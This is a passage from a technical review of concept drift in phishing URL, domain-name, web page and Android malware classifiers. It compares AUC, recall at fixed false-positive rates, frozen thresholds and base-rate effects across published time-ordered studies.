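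### Recall at a strict threshold

Schvartzman and colleagues reported both kinds of score for URLs newer than their training data. Monthly scores declined, but the figures below cover the whole test period. Each is the mean of five training runs.

| Model | AUC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| URLNet | 0.983 | 78.0% | 52.1% |
| URLTran | 0.987 | 83.1% | 57.4% |
| URLNet with added URL counts and DNS data | 0.989 | 83.2% | 55.6% |

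Despite its AUC of 0.983, URLNet missed 22% of the malicious URLs at an FPR of 1% and nearly half at 0.1%. The extended URLNet had the highest AUC of the three but only the second-highest recall at 0.1%. That order could be due to chance, since URLTran's recall varied by about three points between runs.

The gap between AUC and recall comes from how AUC weights thresholds. *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) shows that AUC equals ½ plus the average of recall minus FPR over all thresholds, with equal weight on every share of items flagged. Flagging the top 80% of URLs therefore counts as much as flagging the top 1%. On the ROC curve, the thresholds with an FPR below 0.1% occupy a strip 0.001 wide. A classifier that caught no malicious URLs until its FPR reached 0.1%, and all of them from there on, would have an AUC of 0.999.

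A rough model shows how recall changes with AUC. Let benign scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and let malicious scores follow the same curve shifted to the right. The size of the shift then fixes both AUC and recall:

recall = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) − z)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and z is the threshold, which is 2.33 for an FPR of 1% and 3.09 for an FPR of 0.1%.

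| AUC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.983 | 75% | 46% |
| 0.970 | 63% | 33% |
| 0.950 | 50% | 22% |

The first row is fairly close to URLNet's measured recall. AUC falls only from 0.983 to 0.950, but recall at 0.1% FPR falls by more than half.

Recall can also fall to zero with almost no change in AUC. Suppose 0.2% of ordinary pages adopt a new kind of sign-in form that the classifier scores above every phishing page. To keep the FPR at 0.1%, the operator has to raise the threshold until the filter flags only half of these pages, and it then flags no phishing. AUC falls by at most 0.002, because the new pages appear in only 0.2% of the pairs of phishing and ordinary pages used to calculate it.

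### Frozen thresholds and shifting scores

Measuring recall at a fixed FPR requires the threshold that gives that FPR. A company has to choose the threshold in advance from validation data, and that threshold may give a different FPR on later data. Nguyen and colleagues knew of no earlier malware study that had clearly chosen its threshold in advance. Researchers commonly choose it from the test set, which could make recall estimates wrong by 35% or more.

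Nguyen and colleagues propose a score that penalises any false positive rate (FPR) above the target: recall − max(actual FPR − target FPR, 0) / target FPR. A detector with 90% recall and an actual FPR of 0.11% scores 0.8 if the target was 0.1% and −9.1 if the target was 0.01%.

The bell-curve model shows why AUC cannot detect this problem. If every score, malicious and benign, shifts by the same amount, the items keep their order and the AUC stays the same, but the frozen threshold now cuts both curves at a different point.

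| Change in all scores | AUC | Actual FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 0.10% | 46% |
| Up by 0.3 | 0.983 | 0.26% | 58% |
| Down by 0.3 | 0.983 | 0.035% | 35% |

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a decision-tree model on the first three months of BODMAS, a dated collection of Windows programs. He chose a threshold for an FPR of 0.1% from the same period and tested each later month separately. He also retrained a second model every month. The table shows selected months.

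| Month | AUC, frozen | Recall, frozen | FPR, frozen | Recall, retrained | FPR, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.9993 | 97.8% | 0.05% | 97.8% | 0.05% |
| January 2020 | 0.9995 | 98.5% | 0.35% | 99.1% | 0.34% |
| February 2020 | 0.9986 | 98.6% | 0.62% | 95.9% | 0.03% |
| July 2020 | 0.9995 | 96.2% | 0.06% | 99.5% | 0.19% |
| September 2020 | 0.9997 | 96.2% | 0.10% | 99.5% | 0.12% |

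The lowest AUC, 0.9986 in February, is still nearly perfect, but the frozen threshold produced six times as many false alarms as intended that month. Recall alone would also be misleading, because the frozen model caught more malware than the retrained one in February but produced about twenty times as many false alarms. In January, retraining made almost no difference to the false positive rate.

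The February rise was temporary, and large shifts may be uncommon. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) tested thresholds set on validation data and found that the FPR on later Windows files mostly stayed slightly above its target. In a few periods, such as October in the EMBER 2018 data, it was much higher for every model regardless of training method, which suggests that the incoming files had changed. Lee and colleagues found a more lasting problem in domain-name classifiers, whose FPR and missed detections both rise as the gap between training and test years widens.

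Changing the model can shift scores too. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) examines malware detectors that users patch by training them on harmless files the detectors had flagged. Patching left AUC almost unchanged, but recall at the original threshold fell by 48.3%, even though nothing had drifted. A company therefore needs to choose a new threshold each time it retrains its classifier.

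### Pooled and yearly AUC

Researchers who test over several years can compute one AUC from all the test items together. This pooled AUC usually differs from the average of the yearly AUCs, because pooling also compares malicious items from one year with benign items from another. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on medical data, gives the exact formula for two groups of patients. With any number of years in place of the groups, it becomes:

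pooled AUC = Σ_i Σ_j m_i × b_j × A_ij

Here m_i is the share of malicious items from year i, b_j is the share of benign items from year j, and A_ij is the probability that a malicious item from year i scores higher than a benign item from year j. The yearly AUCs are the terms where i = j. With five years of equal size, they carry only a fifth of the total weight.

In the bell-curve model, two years could each have an AUC of 0.983 even if every score were one standard deviation higher in the second year.

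| | Benign, year 1 | Benign, year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, year 1 | 0.983 | 0.921 |
| Malicious, year 2 | 0.998 | 0.983 |

If both classes are spread evenly over the two years, the pooled AUC is the average of the four cells, 0.971, which is lower than the AUC in either year. If 90% of the malicious items come from year 2 and 90% of the benign ones from year 1, the pooled AUC rises to about 0.99, higher than in either year. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) derives the same effect for X-ray images, where pooling several datasets can also raise or lower the AUC.

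Pooled AUC can be far lower than the AUC within each group. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) constructs a score that separates the classes perfectly within every group but otherwise ranks examples almost entirely by group. With five equal groups, its pooled AUC is 0.6.

Pooling can also change which model looks better. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 methods of estimating a language model's uncertainty and found 66 pairs in which one method won on each of four tasks but lost on some mixture of them. Putting each method's scores on a common scale across tasks removed all 66 reversals. The same arithmetic applies when the pooled groups are years instead of tasks.

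Pooling is even riskier when the model changes every year, as in a sliding-window test, because each model may score on its own scale. According to *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018), pooling scores from separately trained models can bias AUC badly, usually downwards. Averaging the models' separate AUCs removes this bias, but the average is noisy when the datasets are small.

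### Precision and the base rate

Neither AUC nor recall at a fixed FPR gives the share of alarms that are correct, which is the precision. Let r be the base rate and R the recall. Among N pages, rN are malicious, and the filter flags R × r × N of them. It also flags FPR × (1 − r) × N benign pages. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms cancels N:

precision = R × r / (R × r + FPR × (1 − r))

Consider a million pages with a base rate of 0.05%, or 500 phishing pages, and a filter with 90% recall.

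| FPR | Phishing pages flagged | Benign pages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 450 | 19,990 | 2.2% |
| 1% | 450 | 9,995 | 4.3% |
| 0.045% | 450 | 450 | 50% |

Doubling the FPR from 1% to 2% roughly halves the precision, but raising the FPR by one percentage point at every level of recall would lower the AUC by only 0.01.

Dalton and colleagues ran the same trained models on PhreshPhish test sets with different shares of phishing pages. The table compares their best model, the further-trained text model, with the linear model. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall.

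| Base rate | Best model: average precision | Best model: precision at 90% recall | Linear model: average precision | Linear model: precision at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0.978 | 0.975 | 0.955 | 0.896 |
| 5% | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.861 | 0.595 |
| 1% | 0.876 | 0.543 | 0.684 | 0.219 |
| 0.1% | 0.688 | 0.156 | 0.319 | 0.030 |
| 0.05% | 0.605 | 0.089 | 0.223 | 0.015 |

All the test sets come from the same period and differ in how much phishing they contain, so none of this decline is temporal drift. Solving the precision formula for the false positive rate gives about 0.7% for the best model at a 24% base rate, 0.8% at 1%, and 0.5% at 0.05%, so the model was no worse at telling phishing pages from legitimate ones at the lowest base rate. The 0.5% figure is probably lower because of averaging over 586 samples with very few phishing pages in each.

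The models differ clearly at low base rates. At a base rate of 24%, the linear model's average precision is only 0.023 below the best model's, but at 0.05% it is less than half the best model's.

In a multi-year test, a change in the class ratio could be mistaken for ageing. If a test set contained 24% phishing in one year and 1% two years later, the best model's average precision would fall from 0.98 to 0.88 even if it ranked pages equally well in both years. A rise in the malicious share can also hide ageing by raising the score. Kan and colleagues, who require a realistic class ratio for a fair test, tested one Android detector on the same years with two different mixes. Its F1 was 0.39 with 10% malware and 0.80 with 90%.

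### What to report for each year

AUC is useful for comparing years with different class ratios because it does not depend on the base rate. A classifier that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5 and a recall of 1% at 1% FPR whatever the class proportions, as *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) points out. But its average precision would be about 0.24 in a year with 24% phishing and 0.01 in a year with 1%.

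Some researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve when malicious items are rare, but McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that it is not generally better in such cases. Its advantage for filters is that it favours the model that does better at low FPRs when the ROC curves of two models cross, according to *Resolving power* (2023), but the estimate is imprecise when the sample is small and positives are rare.

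Baranovski restates the statistician David Hand's 2009 objection that if AUC is read as an average over how serious errors are, the weights differ from model to model. AUC is therefore safer as a measure of ranking than of the harm a filter does or prevents.

The measures respond to different changes, so a yearly test needs more than one of them.

| Measure for each test year | Does worse ranking affect it? | Does an equal shift in all scores affect it? | Does the base rate affect it? |
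|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | Yes, but weakly at strict thresholds | No | No |
| Recall at a fixed FPR, threshold reset each year | Yes | No | No |
| Recall and FPR at the frozen threshold | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average precision | Yes | No | Yes |
| Precision and F1 at the frozen threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every yearly test should report the first three rows, along with the number of malicious and benign items. If recall stays high after resetting the threshold but the FPR at the frozen threshold has risen, the scores have shifted and a new threshold would help. If recall falls even after a reset, the model ranks items worse in the range that matters. Recall after a reset is a best case because it uses test-year labels that a company would not have had when it chose its threshold.

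Researchers can then use the formula to calculate precision at the same stated base rate for every year, so that changes in the class ratio don't affect the comparison. The benign sample also has to be large enough to measure the chosen FPR. With 100,000 benign items, an FPR of 0.001% corresponds to only one false alarm.

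## Results for URLs, domain names and web pages

Researchers who trained URL and web page classifiers on earlier data and tested them on later data have measured different declines in performance. One model lost about a quarter of its score in three years, while in other experiments the loss was close to zero. Several studies use different data sources for different periods, so some of the measured declines may have causes other than ageing. Few researchers report recall at a threshold chosen in advance.

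### Full URLs

Schvartzman and colleagues collected 22.3 million URLs from 2020 to 2023. They trained URLNet, URLTran and their extended URLNet on the 18.2 million first seen before September 2022, then tested the models separately on each later month. Every model got worse over the months. The extended URLNet always beat the plain one and sometimes beat URLTran. The size of the decline is unclear because the monthly scores appear only as a graph and the team published no score for held-back URLs from before the cut-off.

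The mix of malicious URLs also changed between the two periods. Based on the counts, URLs that spread malware made up 26% of the malicious class in the training data and 46% in the test data (the percentages printed beside the test counts do not match them). If a model recognises phishing URLs more easily than malware URLs, this change alone lowers its recall. The change could reflect what attackers did or which feeds the team used.

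The DNS data in the extended model may contain a signal that would not exist in live use. The team entered a default value for any domain that no longer answered a DNS query. If they made the queries when they assembled the dataset, many phishing domains from 2020 would already have stopped responding, and the default value would have marked a URL as both old and malicious. Newer phishing domains are more likely to respond, so the signal would be weaker in the test months. It cannot explain the whole pattern, because plain URLNet and URLTran use no DNS data and declined too.

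URLNet still had an AUC of 0.983 over the whole test period, but Tsai and colleagues got 0.693 from the same architecture on their own later URLs. A gap that wide probably comes from differences in which URLs each team collected, how they labeled them, and how many of the later campaigns resembled earlier ones.

Wehr's thesis, *Machine Learning for Malicious URL Classification*, is the main evidence for stability. Wehr judged that any loss of performance across the 2.29 million dated URLs would be negligible, and left open whether there was any loss. Perry (2025) continued this work in *Machine Learning for Malicious URL Classification with expanded Feature Selection*, using a dataset of the same size and adding features from natural language processing. Perry also found drift and "potential performance decay".

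Both theses name the algorithms whose performance held up best over time. Wehr's are three support vector machines, while Perry's are XGBoost (a decision-tree method), logistic regression and naive Bayes. The added features may explain the difference. But if the models barely declined, the rankings would mostly reflect noise and could easily have nothing in common.

Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, measured a much steeper decline. They used about 10,000 URLs from each of four sets dated 2016, 2019, 2021 and 2024, although they introduce their study with phishing emails. They described each URL with features from a pool of 75, covering its characters, domain, ports and redirects. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on one set and tested it on the later ones. Each table cell gives recall, then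 the FPR.

| Trained on | Same year (cross-validation) | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 86.3% / 10.8% | 56.2% / 21.4% | 65.9% / 33.4% | 56.9% / 19.3% |
| 2019 | 83.1% / 14.2% | – | 75.9% / 21.5% | 68.1% / 19.7% |
| 2021 | 78.4% / 16.9% | – | – | 68.9% / 19.7% |

The cells are easier to compare by the AUC of a yes-or-no verdict, which for the 2016 forest was 0.88 within 2016, 0.67 on the 2019 URLs, 0.66 on 2021 and 0.69 on 2024. Gradual ageing would normally have brought further losses after 2019. One sudden drop followed by level scores looks more like a change of source, and the four sets do come from different repositories. Mia and colleagues saw a drop at least as large between two phishing datasets in an experiment that involved no dates.

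The later sets were also inherently harder to classify. A forest trained and tested on 2021 URLs scored only 0.81, so their difficulty accounts for about 0.07 of the 0.22 that the 2016 forest lost on them. The other 0.15 combines the effects of the time gap and the change in data source.

In another experiment, Fernando and Komninos kept the source constant by splitting each of three public datasets, covering one to three years, into earlier training data and later test data. The forests caught 94–97% of the phishing URLs in the later data, with FPRs of 3–6%. Performance did not collapse as it did between the four repositories, but without random-split scores for the same datasets, it is unclear whether it declined slightly or not at all.

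Small differences between scores in this paper deserve little weight. The Bayesian network and the random forest have identical scores within 2021, including precision, which suggests a copying error. Apparent gains also need caution. A neural network trained on 2019 URLs caught 61% of phishing in 2021 and 73% in 2024, but its false positive rate rose from 24% to 53%.

### Generated domain names

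The most detailed yearly figures are for domain names. Lee and colleagues tested whether a model can tell names generated by malware from names on lists of popular sites. They removed the ending of each name, such as ".com", so that changes in the popularity of endings like .tk or .shop could not affect the result. They trained ten existing models and their own, DRIFT, on names from 2017–2019, then tested them without retraining on each year from 2020 to 2025. The table shows five of the eleven models.

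| Model | FPR 2020 | FPR 2023 | FPR 2024 | FPR 2025 | Missed 2020 | Missed 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endgame, a recurrent network | 3.8% | 4.7% | 10.9% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| M-ResNet, a convolutional network | 4.0% | 4.8% | 9.8% | 10.9% | 4.3% | 6.9% |
| HMT, a transformer | 2.3% | 2.8% | 6.6% | 7.2% | 6.9% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 19.9% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 19.1% | 19.3% |
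| DRIFT | 3.3% | 4.0% | 8.8% | 9.7% | 4.0% | 6.7% |

Every model in the table except Llama made more false positives and more false negatives in 2025 than in 2020. If all scores had shifted equally, one error rate would have risen and the other fallen, so a new threshold alone would not have fixed these models. Llama hardly changed, but it already misclassified about a fifth of each class in 2020.

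The share of names that Endgame missed rose gradually, from 5.0% in 2020 to 6.0% in 2021 and 6.5% in 2022. The number of generated names stayed between 19 and 21 million per year, so a change in sample size cannot be the cause.

New malware families were much harder to detect than old ones. Of the 148 families in the data, 83 appear only in the test years. DRIFT missed 14.4% of the names from these families, compared with 5.2% of all generated names in the test, and it still did better than the three other models in that comparison. Overall miss rates stay low because old algorithms keep producing names every year in a style the models have already learned, which makes q high in the earlier AUC formula.

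The overall figures also give most weight to the algorithms that produce the most names. In a separate breakdown by family, DRIFT caught 94% of all names but averaged 67% across families. It caught 24% of the names from nymaim2, a family that joins dictionary words into names such as "runtime-incorrect". The archive lists every name an algorithm could produce, so a family's size in the test is a poor guide to how much of its traffic a network would receive.

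Endgame's false-positive rate more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to real changes in legitimate names, including creative branding and new services. Another cause may be the change in their benign data, which shrank from 15.6 million names in 2022 to 1.9 million in 2024, after Alexa's ranking had closed.

The yearly test sets seem to contain every name listed for that year, because DRIFT's overall accuracy, precision and recall imply that 68% of all test names were malicious, the same share as in the yearly totals. If so, multiplying each year's benign total by Endgame's false positive rate gives the number of false alarms.

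| Test year | Benign names | Endgame's FPR | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 17.6 million | 3.8% | 663,000 |
| 2021 | 14.5 million | 3.6% | 522,000 |
| 2022 | 15.6 million | 3.9% | 607,000 |
| 2023 | 4.7 million | 4.7% | 220,000 |
| 2024 | 1.9 million | 10.9% | 204,000 |
| 2025 | 2.0 million | 12.0% | 242,000 |

From 2023 to 2024 the number of false alarms fell slightly while the number of benign names fell by 60%. The FPR rose because millions of names that Endgame classified correctly were no longer in the test. When the lists stayed about the same size, the FPR barely changed (2020 to 2022) or rose by about a tenth (2024 to 2025).

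The model had probably been trained on many of the easy names. Of the 17.6 million benign names in the 2020 test, 10.2 million (58%) had appeared in the 2017–2019 lists, nearly all of which Lee and colleagues used for training. Endgame's FPR on the remaining 2020 names was at most 8.9%, which is the rate if all its false alarms were on those names.

Assuming the model did no worse on familiar names than on unfamiliar ones, its FPR on unfamiliar names rose from at most 8.9% to at least 10.9%, the overall rate for 2024. The rise may reflect real change in legitimate names, but the 2024 names also came from a different mix of rankings, and the published counts are not enough to separate the two causes.

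The change in the lists also affects the results of a second experiment, in which the team trained three of the models on single years, with 1.5 million names from each class, and tested them on every later year. They report that models trained on 2023 names started with low error rates and got much worse within a year or two. Those later years were 2024 and 2025, when the lists had just shrunk.

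### Web pages

The clearest case of little decline involves scam pages that work by persuasion, such as fake virus warnings, fake downloads and bogus prize draws. *PP3D* (King, Ozen and colleagues, 2025) trained a small neural network on screenshots of pages and the text extracted from them. The training data had 6,512 attack screenshots, tripled by adding altered copies, and 100,000 benign ones. Several months later, a new crawl found 137 attack screenshots from ten campaigns absent from the earlier collection. The model caught 97.8% of them at an FPR of 1%, with an AUC above 0.999.

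That is barely lower than the recall on pages from the original collection, which was above 99%. The team also left out ten of the original campaigns, one at a time, and the model caught at least 99% of the pages in each. New campaigns were therefore about as easy for this model to detect as familiar ones, and in that case a fall in q lowers recall very little.

The later test is small, however. At 97.8% recall, the model missed three of 137 screenshots. If the screenshots were independent, the true recall could be from about 94% to 99%, but they come from only ten campaigns, so the uncertainty is larger. The threshold at 1% FPR depends on about five of the 500 benign test pages.

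Those benign pages also came from the original crawl, so only the malicious pages in the test were newer than the training data. The experiment therefore could not have detected a rise in false alarms like the one Lee and colleagues report. Some of the model's false alarms came from harmless designs that resemble scams, including a shop's "Spin to Win" pop-up, and the FPR would rise if such designs became more common.

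McGahagan found a rapid decline in a very different test. It used the 106,766 sites present in all twelve weekly Alexa snapshots, with labels from Google Safe Browsing, Google's list of dangerous sites. McGahagan trained a random forest on the first snapshot and used it to classify the later ones. The table shows the share of malicious sites it missed, for 99 features taken from earlier research and for 34 that McGahagan selected.

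| Weeks after training | 99 features | 34 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 19.1% |
| 5 | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| 11 | 37.0% | 48.5% |

The performance of forests trained on the sixth snapshot fell at a similar rate, so the decline does not depend on an unusual first week. With the 99 features, the forest produced no false alarms in any week.

The FPR is perfect on roughly 100,000 ordinary sites because the test contains the same sites as the training data, visited again later. The accuracy and miss rates imply that about 2.7% of the sites were malicious in every week, so the labels seem to have stayed the same as well. The forest had already learned the correct label for every site and only had to recognise the site. When a malicious site's page changed, the forest often no longer recognised it and classified it as benign, the far more common class.

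Two other results from the thesis fit this reading. Forests trained on all of the first six snapshots, which included up to six versions of each page, missed only 2.2% of malicious sites a week later and 9.8% after six weeks. A forest trained on an older collection caught 87% of malicious sites in its own data but fewer than 2% in the new collection. The two collections also came from different sources, so this drop cannot be attributed to age alone. The weekly experiment therefore measures how quickly pages stop matching the versions the model memorised, and provides little evidence of how well it detects sites it has never seen.

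McGahagan also reviews earlier tests with short gaps between training and test data. CANTINA+, a phishing detector, had 92% recall at a 1.4% FPR on pages collected two weeks after its training data. Marchal and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.999 with a one-month gap. Basnet reported that the error rate rose by 900% with a three-month gap. Depending on the starting rate, this tenfold rise could make a model useless or only raise its error rate from 0.1% to 1%.

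### Why the results differ

Four of these experiments can be compared by their yes-or-no AUC. "Early score" means the score at the shortest gap each study reports, and that gap is zero in two of the studies.

| Experiment | Early score | Later score | Time between the two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues, screenshots | 0.99 | 0.98 | Several months |
| Lee and colleagues, Endgame | 0.96 | 0.90 | Five years |
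| McGahagan, 99 features | 0.94 | 0.82 | Ten weeks |
| Fernando and Komninos, forest from 2016 | 0.88 | 0.67 | Three years |

Across studies, a longer gap between training and test data does not predict a larger loss in performance. A classifier of web pages lost twice as much in ten weeks as a classifier of domain names lost in five years. Within a single study, the loss usually grows with the gap, as in the steady rise of McGahagan's miss rates, but the rate of loss depends on the kind of data. Many URL datasets also cover too short a period to show a slow decline. *Training Transformers for Information Security Tasks* (Rudd and Abdallah, 2020) used labeled URLs from two to three months of late 2019, which cannot be split to test a gap of a year.

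In McGahagan's experiment, the share of malicious sites that the forest missed rose from 11% to 37%, while its accuracy fell only from 99.7% to 99.0%. Someone who looked at accuracy alone could reasonably call the loss negligible. Wehr's conclusion that decay was negligible therefore needs to be checked with another metric, and recall at an FPR of 0.1% would be the most informative.

**Sources and diversity.** A model trained on one narrow collection learns patterns specific to that collection, so it does worse on data from another source, whatever the dates are. This probably explains much of the drop between the four URL datasets of Fernando and Komninos, who found no collapse when the training and test data came from the same dataset. The problem also affects tests that keep the same named source, because the source itself can change, as the popularity lists did in 2023 and 2024. More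 diverse training data should help with both kinds of change, but none of these studies varied the diversity of the training data while holding everything else fixed.

**Features.** The most stable model used the appearance and wording of scam pages. A fake virus warning has to alarm the visitor, so its author can change the domain, host and HTML every day but cannot easily drop the large red message. In contrast, the tokens that Tsai and colleagues studied, such as "poefh3dpzd", don't help persuade anyone, so an attacker can drop them without losing anything. This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies also differ in their data, their time gaps and the kinds of attack they cover.

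Stable features do not protect a model against an attacker who targets it directly. King and colleagues altered the extracted text and added faint noise to the screenshots, chosen to mislead the model. Recall at a 1% false positive rate fell to 56% with moderate changes and to 4% with the strongest ones. Training on altered examples brought recall back above 98% for the same types of change.

When a test set shares items with the training data, the initial score is inflated, and it falls as those items change or drop out. All of the sites in McGahagan's test were in the training data, as were more than half of the benign names in Lee and colleagues' 2020 test. This overlap therefore explains part of the steep decline in McGahagan's test and part of the jump in false alarms in Lee and colleagues' test. None of the campaigns in King and colleagues' later test were in the training data.

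Researchers could measure this effect by scoring repeated and new items separately in each test year. Lee and colleagues have released their dataset, so anyone could do this for the domain names and see how much of the rise in false alarms remains.

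## Results for malware, and how they compare

Malware researchers have run longer time-ordered tests than URL researchers, mainly because the AndroZoo archive stores millions of dated Android apps with their VirusTotal results. Classifier performance fell steeply in most of the Android tests and less in tests on Windows programs and PDF files.

### Re-testing published detectors

Published F1 scores for Android malware detectors had reached 0.99 when Pendlebury and colleagues re-tested three detectors for the first version of *TESSERACT*. They used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malware. Drebin classifies apps with a linear support vector machine, using features such as permissions, system calls and web addresses. DeepDrebin uses the same features with a neural network. MaMaDroid models which types of system function call which others and classifies apps with a random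 forest.

Kan and colleagues repeated the test on the extended dataset but dropped MaMaDroid, which had performed worst. In both tests, the detectors were trained on 2014 apps and were not updated afterwards.

| Detector | Test years | F1 in ten-fold cross-validation | AUT of F1 in time order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 2015–2016 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 2015–2016 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| DeepDrebin | 2015–2016 | Similar to Drebin | 0.64 |
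| Drebin | 2015–2018 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| DeepDrebin | 2015–2018 | 0.84 | 0.49 |

Kan and colleagues also report F1 over the whole test period, 0.47 for Drebin and 0.36 for DeepDrebin. But DeepDrebin's error counts give an F1 of about 0.46, so the two classifiers probably degraded about equally.

MaMaDroid's published F1 of 0.99 came from a test with 86% malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware for both training and testing, its F1 was 0.97 in cross-validation and 0.96 in time order, so its performance appeared almost unchanged over time. F1 is high in such a test even for a program that flags every app, which has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.9, and therefore an F1 of 0.95. Drebin scored 0.94 in the same time-ordered test, slightly worse than flagging everything.

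With 10% malware, the decline is clear but uneven. These are Drebin's scores for each quarter of the extended test.

| Year | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 2016 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 2017 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 2018 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

Drebin's score was 0.10 below its cross-validation score in the first quarter, held steady for six months, and then fell in steps with partial recoveries. DeepDrebin's score stayed within 0.09 of Drebin's in every quarter, including the collapse at the end of 2018. The two detectors use the same features but different learning methods, so the changes in score probably come from the apps rather than from either model.

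Drebin missed about 53% of the malware in 2015–2016 and 70% in 2017–2018, assuming the extended dataset contains the earlier one. It appears to, since the published counts imply 57,740 apps from 2014 in both. Drebin's false positive rate (FPR) also rose, from 0.9% to 2.2%.

### Twelve years of Android apps

Haque and colleagues extended the Android record to 2025 with LAMDA, a dataset of 1,008,381 apps and 1,380 malware families. Only ten of those families appear in every year from 2013 to 2024. The team tested four detectors on LAMDA and on API Graph, an older Android dataset. The scores below are for LightGBM, a decision-tree method that had the highest F1 on the earliest test data of each dataset.

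| Dataset | Test years | F1 | AUC | Malware missed | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMDA | 2013–2014 (held back) | 0.975 | 0.996 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| LAMDA | 2016–2017 | 0.595 | 0.741 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| LAMDA | 2018–2025 | 0.472 | 0.780 | 64.1% | 1.3% |
| API Graph | 2013 | 0.860 | 0.989 | 22.4% | 0.33% |
| API Graph | 2014 | 0.668 | 0.959 | 47.7% | 0.48% |
| API Graph | 2015–2018 | 0.682 | 0.957 | 45.0% | 0.61% |

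Most of LAMDA's early decline happened between 2016 and 2017. The F1 for those two years has a standard deviation of 0.28 across years and repeated runs. If the runs differed little, F1 must have been close to 0.9 in 2016 and 0.3 in 2017. The same reasoning gives miss rates of about 20% in 2016 and 80% in 2017. The shortage of malware in the 2017 data cannot explain such a rise in misses.

F1 then recovered in 2019–2022, even though those years are further from the training data, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. Malware was scarce in those last years too. Without yearly miss rates, it is hard to know how much of the second drop is due to ageing. The archive may also have drawn on different markets in years when it held little malware.

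On API Graph, scores drop in the first year and then stay level. AUC fell by only 0.03, while the share of missed malware doubled. Haque and colleagues conclude that LAMDA contains stronger drift and is the more realistic benchmark. The evidence for stronger drift is good, but part of the difference probably comes from the way API Graph was built, including its stricter threshold of 15 detections for labelling an app as malware. According to Chow and colleagues, API Graph's benign apps come from Google Play and its malware from VirusShare, a malware collection. A classifier could partly learn to tell the two sources apart, and that cue would stay useful in later years.

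Haque and colleagues also estimated which 100 features most influenced a detector's verdicts in each month. On LAMDA, the lists for neighbouring months had a Jaccard distance of about 0.9, meaning they shared only about 18 features. Each estimate used 100 test apps, so some of this turnover is noise. The lists for API Graph became more similar over the years.

### Three views of the same apps

LAMDA relies on static features, so it cannot show whether an app's behaviour changes more slowly than its contents. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *McNdroid*, using 858,859 apps from the same archive and years. They recorded each app's static features, its behaviour in a sandbox, and a graph of which functions call which. Several of these researchers also worked on LAMDA, so the two benchmarks are not independent.

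They trained only on 2013 data and used 2014 as the reference year. The table shows three of the six models they trained on static features.

| Model | F1, 2014 | F1, 2016–2017 | F1, 2018–2025 | AUC, 2014 | AUC, 2016–2017 | AUC, 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.916 | 0.403 | 0.357 | 0.984 | 0.823 | 0.840 |
| Neural network | 0.906 | 0.431 | 0.282 | 0.974 | 0.773 | 0.812 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.900 | 0.439 | 0.333 | 0.971 | 0.739 | 0.798 |

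Kamol and colleagues note that models do not always perform worse in the far years than in the near ones. On static features, all six models had a lower F1 but a higher AUC in the far years. They were therefore slightly better at ranking malware above benign software among the newer apps, but either their thresholds suited the newer apps less or malware was scarcer among them. The gap between near and far years is small compared with the year-to-year variation, which was often 0.2 or more in F1.

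The best combination of the three views gave LightGBM an F1 of 0.397 in the near years and 0.479 in the far years. Kamol and colleagues used the test scores to pick the best combination separately for each period, so some of the rise may come from that selection.

Sandbox features did not hold up better over time than static features. LightGBM's F1 on sandbox features was 0.852 in 2014, 0.347 in the near years and 0.253 in the far years, lower than on static features in each period. This is some evidence against the argument that malware authors find behaviour harder to change than bytes, but the sandbox records only what an app does during a short run, and many malicious actions need a trigger.

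Kamol and colleagues trained one detector on each of the three views, and agreement between the detectors also fell over time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.77 in 2014 and below zero in 2024. Kappa can be low simply because detectors flag very few items, so the 2024 figure overstates the disagreement if the detectors flagged very few by then.

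LightGBM's F1 on static features is lower in McNdroid than in LAMDA in every period, although its AUC is higher in both later periods. A second year of training data may have raised the F1 scores on LAMDA, and so may the choice of features. Haque and colleagues built their feature list from the training portions of all the years and kept the 4,561 features that varied most, so a feature that was rare in 2013 but common in 2020 could be included. Kamol and colleagues built theirs from 2013 only, as anyone deploying a detector at the end of that year would have had to do.

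### Ageing baselines from a rival method

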